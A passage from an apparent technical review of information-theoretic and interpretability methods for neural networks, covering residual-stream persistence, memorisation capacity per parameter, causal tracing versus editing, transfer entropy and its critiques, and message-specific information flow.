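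A typical unit's values across the passages had a correlation above 0.8 from one recording to the next, even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. Attention steps changed the units less than MLP steps did. Adding a small vector to a large one leaves every coordinate nearly unchanged, whatever axes one uses, so the stream keeps its contents by default. Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless find this continuity surprising, because nothing in the architecture makes one set of axes for the stream more natural than another. Since the continuity arises in any set of axes, high persistence is weak evidence that the model has learned to store something in a particular unit.

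They also calculated the mutual information between each unit's values at successive points. If we treat depth as time, this is AIS with k = 1, although they don't use the term. The mutual information fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. This is odd because, for two normally distributed variables, a rise in correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the mutual information from 0.74 to 1.20 bits.

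Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that complicated nonlinear relationships in early layers give way to simple linear ones. The result may instead be an artifact of their published formula, which sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells. True mutual information doesn't depend on scale, but this sum shrinks as values spread out, and the activations grew with depth. The correlations are therefore safer to rely on.

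In a further experiment, they moved the stream to artificial starting points at different depths. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, it tended to return towards its usual path, while changes at the first and last layers had more erratic effects. They used only one prompt, but the result suggests that later layers can undo a change rather than preserve it.

### Persistence along the text

A transformer also has to carry information from one token to later ones. Only attention does this, so the model's record of the earlier text consists of its keys and values, as *L$^2$M* (2025) explains. The values are the vectors that attention heads copy, and the keys determine how well each position matches the one attending to it. The record grows linearly with the length of the text.

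In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured persistence in the residual stream rather than in this record. They took the dot product of the vectors at two token positions and averaged it over many texts, for different distances between the tokens. The resulting autocorrelation shows how long the activations keep pointing in similar directions.

Autocorrelation and AIS measure different things. A value that changes sign at every token would have a strongly negative autocorrelation at a distance of one token, but AIS would count it as stored. If a model wrote the same fact in unrelated directions at different positions, the autocorrelation could be zero even though the positions still shared the information.

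In both artificial and real text, the autocorrelation lasted longer in deeper layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute this to hidden variables, such as the topic, that govern long stretches of text and that the model encodes in the same direction throughout each stretch. They first tested this on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A program generated each sentence by starting with one symbol and replacing every symbol with two new ones, five times. Every hidden symbol therefore governed a known span of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens.

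They trained a five-layer transformer on these sentences and used regression to find which hidden symbols each position encoded. Early layers encoded symbols with short spans, and deeper layers encoded ones with longer spans. In layer 4, each symbol's contribution to the autocorrelation disappeared once the two positions were no longer in the same span. Together, the predicted contributions accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured values. During training, the autocorrelation extended to longer distances in stages, each when the model learned another level of the hierarchy. Because the hidden variables were known, these results are strong evidence for the explanation.

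Real text has no such answer key, so they used features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any token. In five open models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, features in deeper layers tended to stay active for more tokens in a row, and layers with longer-lasting features had larger total autocorrelation. Features that are active more often would have longer runs of active tokens by chance, so they shuffled the token positions within each text, which keeps each feature's frequency the same. Most of the increase in run length with depth then disappeared, so frequency was not the main cause.

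Part of the autocorrelation came from the average activation of each text, which doesn't depend on word order. Once this average was subtracted, the total autocorrelation no longer rose steadily with depth but levelled off in roughly the second half of the network.

They also removed features from the recorded activations. Removing one persistent feature reduced the autocorrelation by between 3.0% and 13.3%, depending on the model and the texts, while removing an active but short-lived feature reduced it by at most 0.7%. This confirms that persistent features contribute more to the autocorrelation than short-lived ones. But they changed only the recordings and didn't run the model onward from the changed activations, so the experiment can't show whether later computation depends on the persistent features.

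It also doesn't show that one position keeps a feature and passes it to the next. Before the first layer, each position's vector depends only on its own token and its place in the text, yet the autocorrelation isn't zero, because texts repeat words. Similarly, the forwarding unit appears to store information when its input is correlated. In deeper layers, every position can use attention to recompute the topic from the same earlier words.

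Correcting for the input doesn't resolve this either. If the input is the whole text so far, it determines every vector, and the corrected AIS is zero everywhere. If the input is only the current token, any information about the earlier text that neighbouring positions share counts as storage, even if the model recomputed it at the later position.

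## Storage in weights, which activity measures do not see

AIS cannot detect an association stored in constant weights, such as the one between "Barack" and "Obama". Activity measures pick up some effects of the weights, because the weights determine which activations follow which, but these measures can't show whether the network looked up a result or calculated it.

### A table and a rule with the same values

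The MLP block described earlier used two hidden neurons with activation r(x) = max(0, x) to calculate the XOR of two coin flips, A and B, and write it into C. Another block could store the answers in a table. One hidden neuron, r(A−B), is active only when A is 1 and B is 0, and another, r(B−A), is active only when A is 0 and B is 1. Each neuron's output weight is its table entry, 1. The other two input pairs need no neuron because their entries are 0.

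Both blocks write the same value into C for every input, so the storage, transfer and synergy measured for C are the same. Even the two hidden layers have the same entropy, 1.5 bits. Replacing every answer in the table with its opposite would make every output wrong but leave the measurements for C unchanged, because swapping 0 and 1 is a reversible relabelling.

Calling the second block a table is partly a choice of description, because it has only four possible inputs and its two neurons add up to |A−B|, which is also a rule. The difference matters when training covers only some of the possible inputs, because a network that has learned the rule can answer the rest, while a table has no entries for them. The measures could be identical for both on the training inputs.

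### Bits stored per parameter

One way to measure storage in weights is to train a model on facts with a known information content and count how many bits it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists. Together with a random pronoun, these contribute about 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds more. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but the employer determined it, so it added no information.

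After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a parameter is one adjustable number, usually a weight). With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

It is harder to count memorised bits in ordinary text, because a model can predict some of it without having seen it. A model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised it or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular training data, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. If X is the dataset, Θ the true process and Θ̂ the trained model, then:

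Unintended memorisation = H(X|Θ) − H(X|Θ,Θ̂)

This has the same problem as AIS, because a single dataset and a single trained model have no entropy. Morris and colleagues therefore replace entropy with the length of the shortest description, which is defined for single objects. They estimate it from the probabilities models assign, since a text with probability p can be encoded in −log₂ p bits. They use a reference model in place of the true process. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1/1,024 and the trained model gives it 1/8, the description shrinks from 10 bits to 3, so the trained model has memorised 7 bits. An arithmetic sum that both models predict equally well adds nothing to the amount memorised.

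In one experiment, small models were trained on random sequences, where there is nothing to generalise, to find the most they could memorise. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Individual models in 16-bit precision ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, and doubling the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best weights.

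They also trained models on real text. When the training set was large enough, the models reproduced training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. Reproducing a training passage word for word therefore does not prove that the model stored it.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) compared a table with a rule more directly. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division, in which numbers wrap around at a prime, using half of all possible pairs. They also trained the same models on an equal number of random labels, which can only be stored as a table. These models had a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. For several primes, the smallest models that answered nearly everything correctly, including the pairs left out of training, had slightly less capacity than a table of the training answers would need. This shortfall suggests that the models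 learned a rule, although it is small and the capacity is an estimate. Their correct answers to new pairs also point to a rule.

A model with enough capacity to store a table won't necessarily learn one. Morris and colleagues report that models memorise text until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise, but Song and Ye found that models with room for the whole table could still generalise without memorising first. In their experiments, the outcome depended on speed. Larger models memorised faster, and a delay between memorising and generalising appeared at roughly the size where memorisation became faster than generalisation.

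*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the earlier estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are not public. Song and Ye's figure is much lower, which suggests that capacity per parameter depends on the architecture and the task, so I would not assume the same value for an unfamiliar model without checking.

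Capacity is also a total for the whole model, so it doesn't show where facts are stored. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no MLP blocks still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so attention weights can evidently hold facts too. This doesn't show where an ordinary transformer stores them.

### Effective information

Another approach is to set a layer's activations at random and measure what reaches the next layer. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, call the result effective information (EI):

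EI = I(layer 1; layer 2), with every neuron in layer 1 set independently and uniformly at random

Marrow and colleagues sort the activations into bins to keep the information finite. Because the experimenter chooses the values in layer 1, any information about them in layer 2 must have come through the connections. The number of bins changes the size of EI, but in their tests the EI curve for a single connection kept the same shape with 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins.

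For one connection to a tanh neuron, EI rises with the weight until the weight reaches about 1.31, then falls. The information in Saxe and colleagues' one-neuron model also rises and then falls as the weight grows. The largest weights therefore do not necessarily transmit the most information.

When a neuron has several inputs, their effects can overlap. Suppose a neuron adds two random bits. Each input would transmit 1 bit by itself, and Marrow and colleagues call the sum of these separate values, here 2 bits, the sensitivity. But the neuron's output can only be 0, 1 or 2, and an output of 1 doesn't show which input was active, so EI is 1.5 bits. They call the 0.5-bit difference between sensitivity and EI degeneracy.

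They tracked these quantities while training very small networks to classify irises and handwritten digits. They shrank the digit images to 5 × 5 pixels and kept only five of the ten classes, but still used 10 million random samples per measurement. EI changed most when the error was falling fastest, and it changed little in layers that the network did not need.

EI was generally flat during overfitting, when performance on training examples diverged from performance on new ones. If the networks were memorising individual examples at that stage, EI did not register it.

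EI also ignores which activations actually occur. Suppose two binary neurons always have the same value on real inputs, and the next layer computes their XOR. The result is always 0 on real data and carries no information, but EI is 1 bit because the random settings include cases where the two neurons differ. Marrow and colleagues consider independence from the data an advantage, since a network may have to handle unfamiliar inputs. It is a drawback for locating a memorised fact, because the fact concerns particular inputs that random noise will almost never resemble. EI also does not separate the table from the rule in the XOR example, because the inputs there are already uniformly random and both blocks transmit 1 bit to C.

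### Separating memorisation by loss curvature

The loss is the error that training reduces, and its curvature in a given direction describes how sharply it rises when the weights move that way. A memorised example tends to have high curvature, because small changes to the weights can destroy the memory. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that averaging curvature over many examples reverses this pattern. If one example in 1,000 has a curvature of 100 in some direction and the others have none, the average is 0.1, which is lower than the average of 1 in a direction where every example has a curvature of 1. Directions that many examples share therefore have higher average curvature than those that serve a single memory.

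They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers. Using about 20 million tokens of training text, they estimated the average curvature of the MLP weights, split the weight matrices into components, and removed the flattest components in layers 23 to 25. On passages that the original model could continue word for word, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, it fell to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

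The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied, but only 74–86% on questions that required remembered facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it produced the same working as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or whether the edit had damaged a precise method of calculation that few other tasks use.

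This is better evidence of location than a capacity estimate, because removing the components changed the behaviour. However, choosing the layers required a search using passages already known to be memorised. Curvature may not be essential, since a simpler method that split the matrices without using any data reduced recitation to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, and reduced performance on ordinary text by a similar amount.

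Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test in a case where they knew what the network had to memorise. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels. They measured how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights using Fisher information, which Merullo's team had approximated. When they kept only the roughly 45 most sensitive directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, they could not separate performance on the photographs from memorisation of the noise images.

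The result also depended on which images the team used to compute Fisher information, so even a measure of the weights can depend on the choice of inputs. In a network trained with 10% wrong labels, one of the later layers separated the memorised labels well when the team used only correctly labelled images, but less well when they included the wrongly labelled ones.

Their clearest evidence about transformers comes from small models that had to infer a mathematical relationship from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to handle new relationships, then lost some of that ability as they memorised the training ones. Keeping only the sensitive directions in the second MLP block restored about half of the lost ability but made the models worse on the memorised relationships. The same edit to the attention weights in that layer only made performance worse.

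*AI Engram* (2026) uses a similar approximation to look for memory traces in weights, but assumes that a layer's outputs are equally sensitive in every direction. This assumption gives a simple formula but ignores differences in how much each output matters.

### Causal tracing and editing

Causal tracing is a method for finding individual facts in a network. The experimenter runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and runs it again with noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". In one example, this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run, but restores the original activations at a few layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carry information about the fact.

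Researchers had used this method to choose which layer's weights to edit when replacing one fact with another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the method predicts where an edit works best. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and used an editing method called ROME to insert false answers at different layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, where such edits are usually made, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

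Part of the reason may be that ROME's scores left little variation to predict, since they averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. That maximum came from a task designed to resemble tracing, with the same noisy prompt.

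Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing provide different information. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact while the model runs, and editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in that layer.

Later results support this distinction. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. The weights were the same for every prompt, so the traced layer can't simply be where they store the fact.

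*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. The correlation was lower in Dream because edits kept working well at layers where the tracing effect had declined. Ablation and a gradient-based method agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method probably doesn't explain the mismatch. The high correlation in LLaDA is across layers, while Hase's team also asked whether tracing predicts which individual facts are easiest to edit at a given layer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

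The location that tracing finds for a general rule can depend on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tracing effect peaked in earlier layers for a rule's formula and verbal description, but in the middle layers for particular instances of the rule. Editing only one of these groups of layers might leave a model that states the new rule but still applies the old one.

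## Measuring what a component receives: transfer entropy

Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy (TE) in 2000. In practice, experimenters calculate it from a limited number of past states:

TE = I(target's next state; source's last l states | target's last k states)

The source and target can be two neurons, two layers or two agents that exchange messages. Unlike mutual information, TE has a direction. If B copies a new random bit from A at every step, TE from A to B is 1 bit. TE from B to A is 0, because B's past doesn't help predict A's next bit.

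If the target history included in the calculation is too short, storage can look like transfer. Suppose two unconnected units both repeat 0-0-0-1, with the source one step ahead. With a history length of k = 1, TE from source to target is 0.69 bits, because the source's current value always matches the target's next value, which the target's current value often can't predict. With k = 3, the target's own past fully predicts its next value, so TE is 0.

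When there are several sources, one can also condition on the others:

Conditional TE = I(target's next state; source's past | target's past, other sources' past)

In a chain where X influences Z and Z influences Y, TE from X to Y is positive although X has no direct link to Y. Conditioning on Z reduces it to zero, but conditioning can also raise TE. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) report that in the cellular automaton rule 54, the average TE to a cell from its left-hand neighbour rises from 0.080 to 0.193 bits when they condition on the right-hand neighbour.

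Granger causality, an older test, uses linear regression for a similar purpose. It predicts the target from its own past, adds the source's past, and measures how much the prediction error shrinks. Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the two measures are the same up to a constant factor for normally distributed variables. In that case, TE is half the base-2 logarithm of the error variance without the source's past divided by the error variance with it, so a source that halves the variance transfers 0.5 bits. The equivalence fails for other kinds of data. If the target becomes the XOR of its own bit and a random source bit, adding the source to an ordinary linear regression does not reduce the error, but TE is 1 bit.

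### Where the bits of the next state come from

Storage and transfer add up to the entropy of the next state if one takes the sources in turn:

H(next state) = AIS + TE from source 1 + conditional TE from source 2 given source 1 + … + remainder

The remainder is the uncertainty left when all the recorded pasts are known. Lizier and Prokopenko give this identity for elementary cellular automata, where the remainder is zero because the cell and its two neighbours determine the next value. If the XOR target above made an error one time in ten, its 1 bit of entropy would divide into 0 bits of storage, 0.53 bits of transfer and a remainder of 0.47 bits.

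Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, calculated the terms for every rule by which a binary target can combine its own bit with one source bit. These are four of their cases, in bits, for a single step that starts from two independent fair coin flips:

| Target's next state | Entropy | Storage | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
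| Its own bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The source bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND of the two (1 only if both are 1) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

AND treats its two inputs identically, yet when one input is the component's own past and the other is an outside source, transfer is larger than storage. The difference comes from the order of the terms. Whichever input is counted first contributes 0.31 bits, and the second contributes 0.5 because it is measured with the first already known. If both inputs are outside sources, their plain TEs add up to 0.62 bits, 0.19 below the total of 0.81, and their conditional TEs add up to 1 bit, 0.19 above it. Changing the order changes each input's share but not the total, so a claim that a component gets 60% of its information from one source means little without the order.

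The same is true of local values. At the rule 54 glider described earlier, the outcome had a probability of 52%, or 0.94 bits of local entropy. Storage of −1.09 bits and transfer of 2.02 bits from the left-hand neighbour add up to this, apart from rounding, so the right-hand neighbour adds nothing. If we take the right-hand neighbour first, it contributes −0.90 bits and the left-hand one contributes about 2.9 bits.

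### Two cases where the value misleads

The XOR and copying rows of the table are identical, even though the source alone predicts the target's next state perfectly when the target copies and not at all when it computes an XOR. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use the XOR example to argue that TE doesn't measure a flow from source to target. They point out that nothing about the system favours starting with the target's own past. One could equally well start with the source's past, which gives 0 bits, and then add the target's, which gives 1 bit.

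This is the XOR unit that Obst and colleagues used, apart from a one-step delay. Their input-corrected AIS assigns it 1 bit of storage, and TE assigns it 1 bit of transfer. The unit's next state has only 1 bit of entropy, so both measures count the same bit.

TE can also be too low. If a component Z becomes the XOR of two random sources, X and Y, then TE from each source to Z is 0, although together they determine Z completely. Conditional TE detects both influences because it is 1 bit from each source, but adding the two values would give 2 bits for a component that can hold only one.

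Common causes lead to a different error. Suppose a hidden driver D produces a random bit at every step. A copies it after one step and B copies it after two. B therefore always repeats A's value from one step earlier, and TE from A to B is 1 bit even though A sends nothing to B. If we record D and condition on its last two values, TE falls to 0. Conditioning on only the last value isn't enough, because B copies the one before it.

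Now suppose B copies A instead of D. The recordings of D, A and B are the same as before, so TE from A to B is still 1 bit and conditional TE is still 0, even though the link from A to B is now real. Conditioning on D, which removed a false link in the first system, removes a real one here. This matters in neural networks because most components share inputs with many others.

### Prediction and causal effect

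If someone changes A, B changes only in the system where it copies A. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) base their measure on such interventions, which they compare to putting dye in a river. Two places may contain similar water because they share a source upstream, but dye added at one reaches the other only if water flows from the first to the second.

Ay and Polani's information flow from A to B has the form of a mutual information, but its probabilities describe what B does after the experimenter sets A, rather than what B does when A is observed to take a value. The experimenter can also set other variables, S, to block indirect routes. Effective information, described earlier, also sets the source by intervention, but makes all the source's values equally likely. Information flow weights A's values by how often they occur in the system once S is set.

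In one of their examples, two different mechanisms produce identical recordings. X and Y both copy the same random bit. In the first version, Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X if X and Y agree and otherwise takes a random value. X and Y always agree when nobody intervenes, so no calculation on the recordings can distinguish the two versions, and the information X gives about Z once Y is known is 0 in both. Setting Y by intervention gives a flow from X to Z of 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second. However, this flow depends on combinations of values that never occur in normal operation, so it may not be what someone studying the actual computation wants to know.

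Lizier and Prokopenko responded that TE measures how much knowing the source helps to predict the target, while information flow measures how much changing the source would alter the target. They calculated both for rule 54. They mostly used recordings even for the interventional probabilities, which was possible because they knew which cells influence which.

In the regular background, where storage is high, TE was close to zero, but information flow was substantial because changing a neighbour would break the repeating pattern. Along the gliders, TE was high, but information flow was about the same as in the background because the same rule operates everywhere. The average flow from one neighbour was 0.523 bits, well above both versions of TE.

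"Differentiating information transfer and causal effect" concludes that transfer entropy (TE) is closer than causal effect to what people mean when they say that gliders in cellular automata carry information. It recommends first finding a target's causal sources and then measuring TE only from those sources. This is sensible, but it means that TE can't be used to discover the wiring, which is a common reason for calculating it.

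James, Barnett and Crutchfield later made a different critique. They reserve the word "flow" for information in the target that one can attribute to the source's past alone. In the terms of partial information decomposition (PID), TE is the sum of the source's unique information and the synergy between the source and the target's past. Conditioning on the target's past removes the redundant part, as intended, but also adds the synergistic part. They object to reading TE as a mechanism, not to using it to measure how much one series helps to predict another, and they list work on cellular automata among the research that needs re-examination.

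They also suspect that Ay and Polani's measure has the same problem. They are right about the numbers, at least for the XOR target. Imposing the target's own bit gives 1 bit of flow from the source, and imposing the source gives 1 bit of flow from the target's own bit. But I don't think this is an error in a measure of causal effect, because changing either bit does change the result. It becomes an error only if one treats the two values as shares of a total.

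*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) proposes separating information flow into three kinds, all defined from observed data. Intrinsic flow is what the source's past predicts about the target's next state independently of the target's past. Shared flow is what either past predicts, for example when the two series are synchronised. Synergistic flow is what can be predicted only from both pasts together. TE is the sum of intrinsic and synergistic flow, while the mutual information between the source's past and the target's next state is the sum of intrinsic and shared flow.

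The measure of intrinsic flow is based on an idea from cryptography. One person observes the source's past and another observes the target's next state. They try to agree on a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper who sees the target's past. Intrinsic flow is the rate at which they can produce secret bits. This rate is hard to compute, so the paper uses an upper bound, which is the lowest TE obtained by replacing the target's past with any scrambled version of it. For the XOR target, completely scrambling the past lowers TE to 0, so the whole bit is synergistic. For the copying target, no scrambling changes TE, so the whole bit is intrinsic.

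This separates the two identical rows of the table, but it doesn't help with hidden drivers. In the example with D, the intrinsic flow from A to B is 1 bit unless the eavesdropper sees D's past. With the same amount of data, the intrinsic version also produces more false positives than TE, so James and colleagues recommend using TE to test whether flow exists and the intrinsic version to measure its strength.

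The paper applied this to daily rises and falls of 252 stocks and the S&P 500 index. Intrinsic flow from the index was statistically significant for 80 stocks, and no stock had a significant flow to the index. The flows were tiny, mostly below 0.005 bits. The paper describes the index as driving the stocks, but economic news that reaches the index a day before some of its members would give the same result.

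### Recovering known wiring

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested how well transfer entropy identifies real connections. They used simulated evolution to produce circuits of 16 binary neurons connected by two-input logic gates. One set of circuits had to detect the direction of a moving object from two sensors, and the other had to locate a sound from the delay between two ears. They ran 100 populations for each task and kept the circuits with perfect scores, 98 for motion and 71 for sound.

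They used the wiring and a table of all 2¹⁶ circuit states to work out which neurons influence which, excluding connections that never affect the result. They then recorded every neuron during all possible trials of the task, calculated TE between each pair, and counted any value above zero as a link. The conditions were better than in most experiments, with no noise and no unrecorded neurons. One past step was enough to calculate TE because each state depends only on the one before.

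| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real links detected | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Absent links reported as real | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Correct links per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |

Most pairs of neurons have no link, so even the low false-alarm rates produce many errors. In both tasks, more than half of the links inferred with TE were false. Some pointed in the opposite direction to the real influence. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami say this can happen when periodic signals create accidental correlations. Raising the threshold above zero removes real links as well as false ones.

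They attribute the missed links to gates such as XOR, where a single input provides little or no information about the output. To see how much these gates matter, they removed gates one at a time and kept those the circuit needed for a perfect score. From the gate types alone, they calculated that TE would be off by at least 0.25 bits per needed gate in the motion circuits and 0.34 in the sound circuits.

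TE may also have missed connections because the recordings contain only states that occur during the task, while the table of connections covers every possible state of the circuit. TE cannot detect a real connection that matters only in states the circuit never enters. The experiment also used only pairwise TE, so it doesn't show how well conditional TE would have done. The result is still strong evidence against reading a map of pairwise TE values as a wiring diagram.

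### Storage and transfer at different couplings

In *Balanced Information Storage and Transfer in Modular Spiking Neural Networks*, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) varied the wiring and observed how the measures changed. They simulated eight modules of 100 excitatory neurons each, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and a pool of 200 inhibitory neurons, which suppress firing. At first, the excitatory neurons connected only to others in the same module and to the inhibitory pool. They then redirected each connection between excitatory neurons, with probability p, to a random neuron in any module. They did this for 600 networks with different values of p.

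Each module was treated as a single unit with a history of five milliseconds. Storage was the average active information storage of the modules, and transfer was the average transfer entropy between pairs of modules, conditioned on all the other modules.

Storage was highest when p was low. The active module silenced the others through the inhibitory neurons until it became exhausted and another took over, so a module's recent activity predicted its subsequent activity well. Transfer peaked at intermediate p and was low at both ends. In the echo state networks of Boedecker and colleagues, by contrast, storage and transfer peaked together at the edge of chaos, so the two do not consistently rise together or trade off across networks.

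The low transfer at high p is the most useful result for interpreting TE. When p is close to 1, about seven in eight excitatory connections lead to a different module, more than at any other setting. But the modules then oscillate together, so once the activity of the other modules is known, one more module adds almost no information. Transfer is also low at p = 0, although the modules still strongly affect each other through the pool of inhibitory neurons, which Mediano and Shanahan left out of their analysis.

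The paper describes storage and transfer as balanced near p = 0.3. At this setting, the sizes of activity bursts came closest to a power law, a pattern other researchers have found in recordings of brain tissue. The published graph plots the two measures on separate scales, so "balanced" seems to mean that p = 0.3 lies between their peaks, not that the amounts in bits are equal.

### Transfer entropy during training

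The studies above measured TE while a network was running. In the AlexNet feedback experiment, for example, Herzog and colleagues took successive images as time steps. Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) instead used training as the time axis in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples some time after a model has learned its training examples.

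Their model was a tensor network, a chain of small arrays of numbers. Physicists developed tensor networks to describe quantum systems, but this one runs on an ordinary computer. It sorted clothing images, shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels, into dresses, sneakers and bags. A second model classified farmland in satellite data. After every training sweep, the team recorded a number for how strongly each input feature contributed to each class. They then calculated TE between the classes' series at delays of 1 to 10 sweeps, averaging over all pairs of features.

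In the clothing model, the sneaker features formed a few sweeps before the dress features, and TE from sneaker to dress was higher than the corresponding value in the satellite model. Pomarico and colleagues interpret this as a statistically significant causal influence of learning about sneakers on learning about dresses.

The evidence doesn't support that claim. Across six directions at ten delays, the largest difference between the two models was 1.52 standard deviations, below the usual threshold of about 2. It reached 2.78 only when the average was restricted to the features with the strongest contributions. The comparison also uses a different dataset rather than a case where one class is known to have no influence on another, and series that drift during training can produce false positives on their own.

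The classes also have a common driver. In this type of model, they share every array in the chain except one, and each training step updates them together to reduce a single error. If sneakers are easier to learn, their features will settle first and help predict the dress features, even if neither class affects the other. It is also doubtful whether the clothing model grokked, because its accuracy on its training images levelled off near 70%.

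## Tracking information about one chosen variable

Transfer entropy (TE) measures how much a source adds to the prediction of a target, regardless of what the information is about. Suppose two units in an image classifier each send one bit to the next layer. One bit is 1 if the picture shows an animal, and the other is 1 if the background is dark. If each value occurs half the time and nothing else predicts the receiving units, TE is 1 bit for both units, so it can't show which one carries information about the class.

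Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, choose one variable in advance, which they call the message M, and track only information about M. The message could be the correct label or any other property of the input. They point out that Granger causality and transfer entropy don't take the stimulus into account, so neither directly shows what the measured influence is about. In earlier work, they showed that in some networks with feedback, the larger Granger influence runs in the opposite direction to the message.

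### Flow about a message

Their model is a network of nodes that send values along edges at discrete time steps. The message M enters at the first step. An edge from a node to itself represents that node's memory, so stored information also counts as flow. They require any definition of information flow to have one property: if no edge carries information about M at some step, no edge can carry information about M at any later step.

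The obvious definition, that an edge carries flow if its value has positive mutual information with M, fails this test. Let M and Z be independent fair coin flips. One edge carries M XOR Z and another carries Z. As with the earlier XOR coins, neither value alone gives any information about M, so by this definition neither edge carries flow, even though a node that receives both can recover M.

Conditioning on Z solves this case. The difficulty is deciding which edges to condition on in general:

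- One other edge may be too few. If three edges carry M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂, no two of them reveal anything about M.
- All the other edges may be too many. If two edges carry M XOR Z and two carry Z, the others always include a copy of the edge in question, so it adds 0 bits.

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover therefore define an edge as carrying M-information flow if I(M; edge | S) > 0 for some set S, possibly empty, of other edges at the same step. They prove that this definition has the required property, and that if a node's output depends on M, an unbroken path of edges with M-information flow leads from the input to that node.

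The definition also assigns flow to the edge that carries Z, although Z is noise from a node that never received M. No measure based only on recordings from that step can avoid this, because Z and M XOR Z have the same statistical relationship to M. Flow can therefore start at a node that receives none, which Venkatesh and colleagues call an orphan. Flow can also end or multiply, so it isn't conserved.

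Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted this to trained neural networks. All the outgoing connections of a neuron carry the same activation, so they measured flow at neurons. They defined its strength as the largest value over all subsets S of the neuron's layer:

F(neuron) = max over S of I(M; neuron's activation | activations of S)

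For a connection with weight w, they multiplied this by the size of the weight:

F(connection) = |w| × F(neuron)

They describe the weighting as a heuristic. Like conditional TEs, the flows of different neurons don't add up to a total.

Choosing a message avoids infinite values, since no neuron can carry more than 1 bit about a binary label. But on a finite dataset, the exact flow can still stay at its maximum, because an activation that is different for every image also identifies the label. A useful estimate must reflect how well the activation predicts the label for new images.

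### Pruning networks trained on biased data

The 2021 experiments tracked two messages through each network: the correct label and a protected attribute, such as sex, that the output should ideally not reveal. The team trained 100 networks with different starting weights for each of four set-ups:

- Artificial data with three features, two of which helped to predict the label for only one of the two groups. The network had three hidden neurons.
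- Records from the 1994 US census, with sex as the attribute and high or low income as the label. The team sampled them so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes. The network again had three hidden neurons.
- The same census data with more features and two hidden layers of three neurons.
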